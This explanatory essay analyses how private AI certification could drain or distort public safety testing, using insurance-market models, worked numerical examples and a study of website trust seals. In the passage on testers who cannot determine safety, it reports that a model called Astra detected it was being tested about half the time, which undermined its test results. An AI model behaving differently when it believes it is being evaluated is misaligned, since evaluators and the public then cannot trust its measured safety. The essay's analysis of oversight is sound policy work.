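# Adverse selection and public AI safety testing when developers can choose private certification

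## What public testers and private certifiers do

Governments in several countries test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for making biological weapons, often before release. A growing number of private bodies offer to assess the same developers. If developers can choose between the two, the result may be adverse selection, a problem familiar from insurance in which the riskier or costlier cases are the ones that join or stay in a programme. Developers with easy cases might leave for a private assessor, and the government would keep the difficult and expensive ones, perhaps with too little money or support to go on testing.

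A developer preparing to release a new model can submit it to a public tester or go to a private certifier. A public tester is a government body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. A private certifier is a non-government body, for-profit or not, that assesses a developer or model and reports or certifies the result. American developers have both options at the end of 2026. A federal order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, August 2026), and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

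### Testing, auditing and certifying

Testers give a model tasks and measure what it does. Before a model is released, a public tester usually wants access to more than the version customers will use. In May 2026 CAISI announced that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Otherwise, a model's refusals would hide how much it knows. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

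An audit covers more than a model test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology, actions and claims. It provides assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. They look beyond the model because a correct test result can still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many models at once, some of them only in-house, and the one it submits for testing may behave better than the rest. The developer can also switch on a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the test, so that nobody is using the configuration the testers saw.

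A certifier compares findings with a written standard and issues a document stating that the model, product or company meets it. The findings may come from tests, an audit or little more than paperwork, so the word "certificate" alone conveys very little. The British Standards Institution offers several distinct services, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (October 2026). Its performance test for language-model applications provides an evaluation of the results. Customers who pass its product risk assessment receive a certificate and a mark, and a separate certificate covers a company's management system. None of these is the legal conformity assessment that EU law requires for some high-risk systems. According to *AI Certification* (2021), a certificate informs outsiders only when it is accurate, and some attributes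 of a product can't be detected without inside information. A certifier with poor access can do little more than repeat the developer's own account.

Computing has become a large part of the cost of testing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models once through nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks, in this case long tasks with many steps) at about $40,000. Eight runs, for a statistically credible result, would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs are needed because a single run can hide inconsistency. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when success had to be consistent over eight runs.

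An audit takes more staff time from both the auditor and the developer. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and needs access to several versions of a model and some internal documents. The next takes at least months and involves staff interviews, records of safety decisions and accounts of how the company uses its computing power. The top two, which aim to detect deliberate deception by the company, take years and need methods that did not yet exist in January 2026.

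The cost of a certificate depends on the evidence behind it and how often the certifier renews that evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their systems constantly. A certificate valid for three years would therefore be cheap per year but not worth much.

The fee may be the smallest burden that testing places on a developer. The developer also discloses secrets, gives up staff hours and days before a launch, and risks an unwelcome finding. These burdens remain even when a public tester charges nothing, and developers can compare them with what a private certifier would require.

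### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (George Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of adverse selection, using a model of the used-car market. An owner knows whether a car is good but a buyer cannot tell, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so with full information every car could be sold at a price both sides accept. If quality is hidden and the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on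 offer is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, always less than *p*. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof applied the argument to health insurance. As premiums rise, the people who still buy are increasingly certain that they will need the cover, and the average health of applicants gets worse. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. An insurance textbook that Akerlof quotes attributes the problem to customers' freedom to decide whether to buy, which plan to choose, and whether to stay. AI insurers face the same problem. If they cannot tell good risks from bad, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), they accumulate high-risk customers who know they are getting a bargain.

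Developers correspond to the insured, and the public tester corresponds to the insurer. The tester's pool is the set of developers or models that it tests. If the tester asks everyone for the same delay, the same disclosures and perhaps the same fee, a developer whose model is easy to clear gives up more than its case requires. That developer has much to gain from a private certifier that sets its terms case by case. When it leaves, the remaining cases take more work to test on average. If the tester passes that burden on to the remaining developers, the next one may leave for the same reason. Economists call a chain of such exits unravelling.

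Akerlof's paper treats certification as a remedy for adverse selection. Guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas all help buyers tell good from bad. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) supports this point for AI products with a user study that simulates a lemons market. In the study, even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that it reliably marks inaccurate systems. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend audits to counter adverse selection among AI products, where careful developers bear costs that careless ones avoid while making the same claims. A private certificate can therefore improve the market for models while leaving fewer models in the public tester's pool.

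Insurers fear that their safest customers will leave, but public testing may instead lose its riskiest developers. A developer that expects its model to do badly has the strongest reason to avoid a strict tester. If such developers leave, the public pool gets safer, which economists call advantageous selection, and the riskier models end up where the government is not looking.

### Why risk and cost come apart

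A health insurer's riskier members are usually also its costlier ones, because the insurer pays their hospital bills. A public tester pays to find out what a model can do, not for the damage the model does after release, so a riskier model is not necessarily costlier to test. A model is riskier if it has more expected harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. It is costlier if the tester needs more staff time, computing and access to reach a conclusion it will stand behind.

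Catching a dangerous model can be quick because one clear success at a forbidden task is enough, but clearing a model takes enough failed attempts to show that it rarely or never succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt at a simulated attack costs $100. A tester would need two attempts on average, or $200, to catch a model that succeeds half the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that a harmless model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost $30,000, or 150 times as much.

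Real tests show the same asymmetry in another form. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that success rates on its hacking tasks kept rising as testers let models use more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For around 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the budget was too small, and the tester can't tell which without raising the budget until the score stops rising.

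Risk and testing cost are related, though. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so the most capable models, which can do the most harm, tend to be expensive to clear. Small models far behind the leaders are usually safe and cheap to clear. The mismatch between risk and cost arises mainly near the front of the field, where testing a model that might be harmless costs far more than testing one that fails on the first day.

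Testers sometimes spend the money and still cannot determine whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra detected that it was being tested around half the time, so its good behaviour in the tests proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. In such cases, a tester knows what it spent but may never learn how risky the model is, so it will be much easier to gather evidence that costly cases are collecting in a public testing pool than evidence that dangerous cases are.

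### Replacing, adding to or licensing

Proposals for outside assessment vary widely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, lists several, including audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, and a government body that approves systems before release. Adverse selection depends on how the private certificate affects the public test.

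- A replacing certificate excuses the developer from the public test.
- An additional certificate comes on top of the public test, which still applies.
- Under a licensing arrangement the private test is the only one, and the government licenses the certifier. Recent US laws and bills call such a certifier an independent verification organisation (IVO).

Selection out of public testing requires a pool of developers in public testing and a way for them to leave it. Only a private certificate that replaces the public test fully meets both conditions. If the public test remains compulsory, an additional certificate doesn't change who is in the pool. Under licensing there is no public pool, but developers can still sort themselves among certifiers by looking for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

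An additional private certificate leaves the pool intact only if the public test is compulsory, however, and in the United States it is voluntary. The agreements of May 2026 brought every major American developer into voluntary pre-release testing, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A developer with a favourable private audit could stop submitting models without needing a rule to excuse it. The government's framework for voluntary testing was still unpublished in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders could not check what weight, if any, it gave to private audits. In practice, a voluntary system is closer to one where private certification replaces the public test than its formal rules suggest.

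### Four ways for public testing to fail

A public tester is viable if it can keep enough money, staff, access and participants to do its job. It can lose that ability in four ways.

A public tester funded by fees loses income each time a developer leaves for a private certifier. One funded by taxes loses nothing at first, though legislators may later ask why they fund a service that few developers use. Costs are also rising. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from faster releases and soaring computing bills.

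A well-funded tester can also lack skill. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in total work on assessing the safety of the most advanced models at specialised nonprofits and government institutes, and note that most governments struggle to recruit and keep such experts. Private certifiers hire from the same small group. Testers also learn from the cases they see, so a public body that stops seeing the newest models will fall behind even if it keeps all its staff.

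A public tester that relies on voluntary cooperation can lack access even when its budget and staff are intact, because it can test only what developers hand over. Private assessors have the same weakness. Mother Jones writes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and how much such groups may see depends on company policy.

Credibility is the hardest to measure, and a tester can lose it even without a private rival. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to have its staff report informally to a White House office. The request raised doubts about the centre's independence, regardless of the quality of its tests.

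Selection can push these four in opposite directions. A public tester that loses its most expensive cases faces less budget pressure, but its staff get less practice on the models that matter most and its verdicts have less influence. If it loses the cheap cases instead, it saves little and keeps its expertise.

There are four competing views of how private certification affects public testing, or how it should. The first is that developers with safe or cheap cases leave public testing early, which leaves the public tester with less money and support. The second is that the riskiest developers go private, since a lenient certifier is worth most to a company that would fail a strict test. The third is that dividing cases between public and private testers is acceptable, and that the public tester should deliberately be given the hardest ones, with enough funding to handle them. The fourth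 is that private certifiers should do most of the testing, with government licensing and supervising them.

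## The case that private certification drains public testing

Suppose a public tester covers its costs from fees, charges every developer the same amount and cannot stop developers from going to a private certifier instead. The argument is that the developers whose models cost least to test will leave first, and each exit will raise the fee for those still in the pool. This depends on differences in testing costs, not on which AI models are dangerous. Two economic models of insurance markets support the argument, one on how a rival breaks up a shared pool and the other on how far the pool shrinks.

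### How a rival breaks up a pool

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) consider customers who differ only in their chance of having an accident, which they know and insurers do not. Insurers set both a price and how much cover they sell at that price, whereas Akerlof's car owners could only accept or refuse a price. Each customer may hold only one policy.

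An invented example shows the effect of this extra choice. Every customer has $100,000. Half have a 50% chance of losing it all, and the other half have a 10% chance. They are all equally averse to risk, with satisfaction that rises with the square root of wealth. If everyone buys full cover, claims average $30,000 per customer, so an insurer that charges that amount breaks even.

A rival now offers $70,000 of cover for $16,000. Low-risk customers switch, because they save $14,000 and give up cover they will rarely need. High-risk customers stay, because the missing cover matters more to them than the saving. The rival expects to pay out $7,000 per customer and keep $9,000. The first insurer is left with customers who each pay $30,000 and cost $50,000.

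Rothschild and Stiglitz prove that a rival can find such an offer for any contract the two groups share. Economists call it cream-skimming when a provider takes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to another that must accept everyone. The rival in this example does this without knowing who is low-risk, because its customers sort themselves.

If the market settles, each group has its own contract. In the example, high-risk customers buy full cover for $50,000. Low-risk customers also pay a fair price, ten cents per dollar of cover, but can buy only $20,000 of cover. If insurers sold more at that price, high-risk customers would buy it too and the insurers would lose money. So low-risk customers carry most of their own risk, and this doesn't make high-risk customers any better off.

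The market may have no stable set of contracts. If fewer than about one customer in ten is high-risk, subsidising them costs so little that an insurer can profit from a shared contract that both groups prefer to their separate ones. A rival can then draw away the low-risk customers, so the shared contract doesn't last either.

A private certifier could do the same to a public tester's pool. It might sell a two-week assessment at a low fixed price and report only what it had established in that time. A developer would buy the assessment if experts could clear its model in two weeks, but would get little from it if the model needed four months of work. Developers who bought it would give up depth of assurance, much as low-risk customers give up insurance cover.

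### How far the pool shrinks

Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, simplify the problem by assuming that insurers sell one fixed contract and compete only on price. Their graph has three curves and orders customers by how much they would pay for the contract, from most to least.

- The demand curve gives what each customer in the line would pay.
- The marginal-cost curve gives the claims that the insurer should expect from that customer.
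- The average-cost curve gives the expected claims per head of everyone up to that point in the line.

Unlike in most markets, the cost of providing insurance depends on who buys it. The people most eager to buy tend to be those who expect to claim, so each new customer costs less than the one before, and the marginal-cost curve slopes downwards. Average cost also falls, but more slowly, so it stays above marginal cost.

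Competition pushes the price down to the average cost of covering the people who buy, so the market settles where the average-cost curve meets the demand curve. Customers further down the demand curve would pay what their own cover costs, but they go without because they won't pay the average, which includes other buyers' higher claims.

Adverse selection need not drive anyone out of a market. In one of Einav and Finkelstein's examples, 10% of insurance customers cost 20 each and would pay 30, another 60% cost 5 and would pay 20, and the last 30% cost 4 and would pay 7.5. If the price equals the average cost of 6.2, everyone buys, even though the cheapest group pays more than it costs. But if insurers price the middle group separately, the average cost of the other two groups is 8, which is more than the cheapest customers would pay, so they leave. A certifier that specialised in middling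 cases could push the cheapest ones out of a public pool in the same way.

If the average-cost curve lies above the demand curve everywhere, the market unravels completely and nobody buys. This can take years. Health insurers commonly base each year's price on the previous year's average cost, so each year's exits raise the next year's price, a process known as a death spiral.

Knowing that adverse selection exists is not enough to judge how much harm it does. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2008), in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, used differences in price to estimate demand and cost curves for employees' health insurance at Alcoa, a metals company. They found adverse selection but estimated that it did little harm.

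A public testing programme fits this framework closely. In Einav and Finkelstein's basic case, a customer will pay at most the expected cost of their own claims plus a premium to avoid the risk. A developer that must get its model tested somewhere will pay a public tester no more than a private certifier would charge. If private certifiers charge the cost of testing each model plus a margin, the margin replaces the risk premium and the mathematics is the same.

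### Ten developers

Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten developers each need one test a year. The tests cost $1m, $2m and so on up to $10m, for a total of $55m. The public tester charges everyone the average cost of the previous year's cases, which starts at $5.5m. Private certifiers charge each developer the cost of its own test plus $1m. A developer leaves the public tester if a private certifier would charge it less.

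In the first year, the four developers with the cheapest tests can get them done privately for $2m to $5m, so they leave public testing. The remaining six tests cost $7.5m on average, which becomes the next fee. The developers with $5m and $6m tests then leave, since they can pay $6m and $7m privately. The fee rises to $8.5m, and the developer with the $7m test leaves too. The fee then rises to $9m and the exits stop, because the developer with the $8m test would pay the same amount privately.

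| Year | Public fee | Tests whose developers leave | Cost of remaining tests | Fee income | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.5m | $1m, $2m, $3m, $4m | $45m | $33m | $12m |
| 2 | $7.5m | $5m, $6m | $34m | $30m | $4m |
| 3 | $8.5m | $7m | $27m | $25.5m | $1.5m |
| 4 | $9m | none | $27m | $27m | none |

Three developers remain. The average cost of a public test has risen from $5.5m to $9m, while the total cost has fallen from $55m to $27m. Once the fee rises to $9m, the programme breaks even again, so the exits have made it smaller but not insolvent. The tester loses $17.5m during the adjustment because it bases each year's fee on a pool that some developers have since left. A tester that foresaw the exits could avoid this loss by charging $9m from the start.

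The exits raise developers' total costs. The first four to leave together save $8m a year, but the three that stay each pay $3.5m more. The three in the middle also lose, although they left by choice. For example, the developer with the $7m test used to pay $5.5m and now pays $8m privately. It would prefer the original pool, but it cannot make the developers with cheap tests return. All ten together now pay $62m a year instead of $55m, and the extra $7m is the private certifiers' margin on seven tests.

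### Where the exits stop

A short formula gives the stopping point when costs are spread evenly up to some highest cost *b*. Let *m* be the private margin and *x* the lowest cost still in the public pool. The remaining cases have an average cost of (*x* + *b*)/2, and that is the public fee. The cheapest remaining developer would pay *x* + *m* privately. It has no reason to leave once the two are equal:

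*x* + *m* = (*x* + *b*)/2, so *x* = *b* − 2*m*.

The fee at that point is *b* − *m*. If the highest cost is $10m and the margin is $1m, the lowest remaining cost is $8m and the fee is $9m, as in the example. Each round of exits covers half the remaining distance to the stopping point, so the first round is the largest.

The number of developers who stay in public testing then depends on the private certifiers' margin. If certifiers cut it to $0.5m, only the two developers with the most expensive tests stay, while at $2m, five stay. At $4.5m nobody leaves, because even the developer with the $1m test would pay $5.5m privately.

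The margin should include anything else that makes one option more attractive than the other. If each developer would pay an extra $3.5m for a government verdict because its customers trust that verdict more, the effective margin is $4.5m and every developer stays with the public tester. A reputation for good tests therefore protects a public tester in the same way as high private prices. The margin is negative if private certifiers do the same work for less than the public tester. Every developer then leaves, including those that cost the most to test, but because private certification is cheaper rather than because of adverse selection.

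The formula also depends on costs being evenly spread. Suppose nine tests cost $1m each and one costs $10m. The average is $1.9m. If a private test would cost each of the nine developers $2m, they all stay, even though they pay nearly twice what their own tests cost. One model that is very expensive to test does little damage to a pool of many cheap ones. A pool unravels only if costs rise in steps, so that each departure leaves another developer overpaying by more than the margin.

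### When nobody will pay more than $7m

The example so far assumes that every developer gets a test somewhere, whatever the price. But testing is often voluntary, and a developer might skip it if the price is too high. Suppose none of the ten will pay more than $7m.

The first four leave as before. The fee for the other six should now rise to $7.5m, which none of them will pay, so the public programme closes. The developers with $5m and $6m tests can still go private, for $6m and $7m. The four with the most expensive tests would have to pay between $8m and $11m, so their models go untested. Before developers had a choice, all ten paid a fee of $5.5m and had their models tested.

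This form of the argument is the most serious for safety, since the hard cases tend to include the most capable models. It combines two kinds of market failure that economists often confuse, which Hendren (2014) distinguishes in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*. In Akerlof's kind, no customer will pay the average cost of covering everyone at least as risky as themselves, so no insurance can be sold. In the Rothschild–Stiglitz kind, some customers would pay it, so a shared pool is worth having, but a rival insurer can lure away its lower-risk customers. Hendren proves that the two cannot both occur in the same insurance market.

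In the $7m case, all ten developers are initially willing to pay the average cost of testing the pool. Private certifiers then draw away the four that are cheapest to test, which raises the average cost for the remaining six above what any of them will pay. A government can rescue the programme just by keeping those four in, but once they have left, the programme cannot run without a subsidy.

### One public price is enough

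In the insurance models, adverse selection arises because customers know things that insurers don't. The example of the ten developers doesn't depend on hidden information. Even if the cost of every test were published, the same seven developers would leave public testing in the same order, because the public tester charges everyone the same price while private certifiers vary theirs.

Both halves of that condition are necessary. If the public tester charged each developer for its own test, the developer with the $1m test would pay $1m, half the private price, and nobody would leave. If the public tester and private certifiers both charged flat prices, all developers would choose the lower one. The public pool might empty, but its mix of cases would not change as developers left.

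Utility regulators know the first half of the problem well. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* describes prices as free of subsidy if no customer or group of customers could get the service for less from another supplier. A $5.5m fee fails that test for four developers. A similar problem arises in insurance when the law stops insurers from pricing on a trait they can see, such as race. Einav and Finkelstein note that the market effects may be the same as if the trait were hidden.

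Private certifiers do not need to predict costs either, because their prices follow cost if they bill by the hour and charge for computing as it is used. A public tester could do the same, so the argument applies only to one that has a reason to charge a uniform fee, such as wanting to treat companies equally or to avoid scaring off small developers with an open-ended bill.

Offering only one kind of test worsens adverse selection. Gottlieb and Moreira (2024), in *Market Power and Insurance Coverage*, find that competition over a single fixed contract can leave almost everyone without insurance. When insurers can vary the contract, everyone buys some cover under mild conditions, but insurers reduce the cover to attract one another's safer customers. A tester that offered several depths of test might therefore keep more developers but examine some less thoroughly.

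Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko suggest a less damaging design. When they let firms and customers in the Rothschild–Stiglitz model decide what information to disclose, a stable outcome always exists. Low-risk and high-risk customers share one policy, and high-risk customers top it up to full insurance at a price that reflects their own risk. A public tester could similarly offer a basic test at a common fee and charge developers of difficult models for the additional work.

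A uniform delay or disclosure rule can also drive out developers with easy cases, but the burden on the others need not grow as they leave. A fee rises because it must cover the average cost of testing the developers who remain. If the government held the fee at $5.5m and paid the rest of that cost, only the first four developers would leave, and the government would owe $12m a year.

### Fixed costs

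A fee can also rise without selection, because a tester has to pay for secure computers and permanent staff however many models it tests. In writing about cross-subsidy, Baseman distinguishes common costs like these, which cover things every service needs, from costs that belong to only one service.

Suppose the public tester has fixed costs of $20m a year on top of the cost of testing ten developers. The fee starts at $7.5m, of which $2m is each developer's share of the fixed costs. If seven developers chosen at random leave, the remaining tests still cost $5.5m each on average, but three developers must share the $20m, so the fee rises to about $12.2m. The increase comes entirely from lost scale, since the remaining developers are on average no harder to test than the original ten.

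The work a typical case takes helps distinguish selection from loss of scale. Selection raises the staff time and computing per case, while loss of scale raises only the fee. This comparison needs care with AI models because new ones take more effort to clear than old ones, so the work per case can grow even if no developers leave public testing.

The two effects do far more damage together than either does alone. In the ten-developer example, any fixed cost above $1m a year empties the public pool, because each exit now raises both the average cost of a test and each remaining developer's share of the overheads. Even the last developer, whose test costs $10m, can go private for $11m, so it will leave if the tester adds more than $1m of overheads to its bill. Private certifiers meanwhile gain clients and can spread their own overheads more widely, which lets them cut their margins. Public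 testers with large fixed costs and no other income are therefore the most vulnerable to private competition.

### When the tester charges nothing

A tax-funded tester has no fee to raise, but developers have to wait for testing. Hoel and Sæther (2001), in *Public Health Care with Waiting Time*, model a free public health service alongside a private one that charges a price but has no queue. Patients go private if they would rather pay that price than wait. Politicians set the capacity of the public service, and the queue lengthens until enough patients leave to bring demand down to that capacity.

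Suppose the public tester in the example can pay for $27.5m of tests a year. If all ten developers apply at once, their $55m of tests takes two years to clear. If the seven developers with the cheapest tests leave, $27m of tests remains and the queue falls to about one year. Each departure shortens the wait and so gives the remaining developers a reason to stay, whereas under a fee it gave them a reason to leave.

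Suppose that every developer loses $9m for each year it waits. A two-year wait costs $18m, more than any private test, so at first every developer would like to leave. Those with the cheapest tests gain the most from leaving. Once seven have left, the wait costs about $8.8m. The developer with the $8m test would pay $9m privately, so it stays, and the exits stop. The same three developers remain as under the fee, but this time the public tester has a full budget and half the queue.

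Because real developers would not hold back a model for two years, an overloaded public tester would more likely skip some models, cut its tests short or finish them after release. Developers who left for private certification would still help by freeing staff and computing for the remaining models. Hoel and Sæther find that patients who don't much mind waiting can even be better off with a queue than without one, because the people it drives into private care keep paying taxes for the public service.

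Developers also differ in how much a delay costs them, which could reverse the first view. The companies with the most revenue at stake in a launch are likely to have the most capable models, which are also expensive to test. If a month's delay costs such a company $100m, it will hardly care whether a private test costs $5m or $11m. The models that are most expensive to test would then leave the free public queue first, and the public tester would keep the easy ones.

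Evidence from health care is mixed on whether queues drive people out of public services. Besley, Hall and Preston (1999), in *The demand for private health insurance*, found that longer waiting lists in Britain's National Health Service were associated with more purchases of private insurance. In Italy, *Rationing the public provision of healthcare in the presence of private supplements* found that a 10% longer wait reduced visits to public specialists by only about 0.4%, compared with about 3% for a 10% higher charge, and that patients did not treat private specialists as substitutes for public ones. Software companies facing a launch date are probably more sensitive to delay than Italian patients, but neither study can confirm this.

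Private certification can also fail to shorten the public queue. Iversen (1997), in *The Effect of a Private-Sector on the Waiting Time in a National-Health-Service*, shows that a private sector can lengthen the public wait if demand for public treatment is elastic enough and the hospital does not ration admissions to its waiting list. For a public tester, elastic demand would mean that developers came back from private certifiers whenever the queue got shorter. A government that added money would then see little improvement, and might decide to add less.

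Staff may leave along with the cases. According to *Public versus Private Health Care in a National Health Service*, letting doctors work in both sectors crowds out public care and reduces the total amount of care, although the health authority can limit the damage by paying more. Public testers and private certifiers recruit from the same few hundred specialists. If the public tester in the example lost half its capacity to private employers, it would take about two years to clear the three remaining cases, so it would not have benefited from the other cases leaving.

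The greatest danger to a tax-funded tester is losing political support. *Private health care as a supplement to a public health system* (Hoel and Sæther, 2000) discusses how a tax on private care might affect political support for a high-quality public system. Legislators who see that seven of ten developers have gone private may ask why the public tester needs its old budget. If they cut the budget in proportion to the number of users, from $27.5m to $8.25m, the remaining work would take about 3.3 years. Waiting costs each developer $9m a year, so that wait would cost each of them more than $29m, and the developers with the $8m and $9m tests would go private as well. The last developer would only just stay, since its wait of about 1.2 years would cost $10.9m and a private test $11m. This cut is too deep, because the first seven developers to leave made up 70% of the users but only about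 half of the work. But even a cut in proportion to the work, to $13.5m, would bring back the two-year queue that drove those seven away.

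## The case that the riskiest developers go private

If private certifiers are lenient, public testing may lose the riskiest developers rather than those whose models are cheapest to test. Developers with good models would stay, because a pass from a strict tester is worth more to them than a certificate almost anyone can get.

### A lax certificate and a strict test

Suppose customers, insurers and officials rate every developer from 0 to 1 for safety (the figures are invented). They give a safe developer 0.9 and a risky one 0.5 based on reputation alone. A private certifier then sells a lax certificate to every applicant, and customers, insurers and officials rate any developer that holds it 0.8. The risky developer gains 0.3 by buying the certificate, but the safe developer doesn't buy it because it would lose 0.1.

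The public test is strict. Audiences rate a developer that passes at 0.95 and one that fails at 0.2. The safe developer has a 95% chance of passing and the risky one a 30% chance, so their expected ratings are:

- safe developer: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.9125
- risky developer: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.425

The safe developer applies because 0.9125 is slightly better than the 0.9 it already has. The risky developer would fall from 0.5 to 0.425 on average, so it buys the lax certificate instead.

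These readings are assumptions, and the 0.8 is the shakiest. It would be correct if three-quarters of the certificate's holders were safe. But only risky developers gain from buying a lax certificate, so an audience that noticed who held it would lower that figure to 0.5, and the certificate would then improve no one's reputation.

A certificate that replaces the public test is useful to a risky developer even when it misleads nobody. If every developer must take one test or the other, the risky developer cannot skip testing. It expects 0.425 from the public tester, so it prefers the lax certificate even when audiences correctly read that certificate as 0.5. In that case, better-informed customers would not stop the riskiest developers from leaving the public tester, and only changing what the certificate excuses them from would.

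The safe developer gains only 0.0125 from the strict test. A developer gains from applying only if its chance of passing is above (*r* − *f*)/(*g* − *f*), where *r* is its rating without a test, *g* its rating after a pass and *f* its rating after a failure. For the safe developer, that is 0.7/0.75, or about 93%. If the test wrongly failed one safe model in ten, a safe developer with a good reputation would not apply either. An unknown safe developer gains far more from the test. If audiences rate it at 0.5 only because they don't know it, applying raises its expected rating to 0.9125. A strict public tester might therefore attract careful newcomers more easily than famous companies.

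If risky developers left, the public tester's results would also look better. Suppose six safe developers and four risky ones all take the public test, and on average 31% fail. If the four risky ones go private, the failure rate drops to 5%, although no model has become safer. Legislators could take the drop as proof that public testing works, or that they no longer need it. Losing the risky developers might not save the tester much money, since dangerous models can be cheap to catch.

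### Seals on websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay for a seal to show visitors that they handled personal data properly. TRUSTe issued the best-known one. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with these seals deserved more trust than sites without them.

Edelman took a list of about half a million popular sites from an internet provider and looked up each one in data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's systems entered a new email address in each form they found and counted the messages that arrived. They also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of other sites (13,148 of about 528,000). An untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely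 to be certified as a trustworthy one.

Popular or complex sites might have been more likely both to buy a seal and to fail an automated test, so Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and type. TRUSTe's members still did worse, including when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified (about 1%). With so few sites, though, the difference from other sites could be chance. Among sites with downloads or forms, certified sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than the rest, but that difference was not statistically significant either. So Edelman's data show that the stricter seal avoided TRUSTe's clear problem, but they are weaker evidence that it picked out trustworthy sites.

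BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and evaluated them in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine's stricter process created a backlog and lost it customers. It had only 631 certificates, compared with TRUSTe's 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, and it eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

The seal's history also suggests how a reading like 0.8 can last. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that preferred private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator. In January 1998, none of its 28 certified sites was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006, the untrustworthy share had risen to 3.4% of all members. This is lower than the 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. The trend is approximate because Edelman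 had to judge past members by their later conduct. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so the early members' good reputation keeps helping the worse ones that join later.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four offending sites. TRUSTe said that two had left the programme, a database error had put the third on its list, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new scheme. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed companies had held certificates for at least 8 and 13 months and had behaved badly throughout.

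The objection about SiteAdvisor has some force, because SiteAdvisor penalised spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's website rules did not restrict, and Edelman sat on its advisory board. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would have cared about spam and spyware. A later case also casts doubt on TRUSTe's account of its own rigour. The FTC (2015) alleged that from 2006, the year of the reply, to 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual recertifications. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, according to The Register's *Online privacy firm coughs $200k to settle 'deception' charges* (2014).

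Two features of the study limit what it can predict about AI. First, it compares sites with and without a seal at one point in time, so it can't show whether bad sites sought the seal or sites behaved worse once they had it. Second, nearly 95% of TRUSTe's sites were trustworthy. Lax certification was associated with double the risk, but the risk was still small. A difference of that size is easy to detect among half a million websites but would be invisible among a dozen AI developers.

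### Chemical companies and the rule on expulsion

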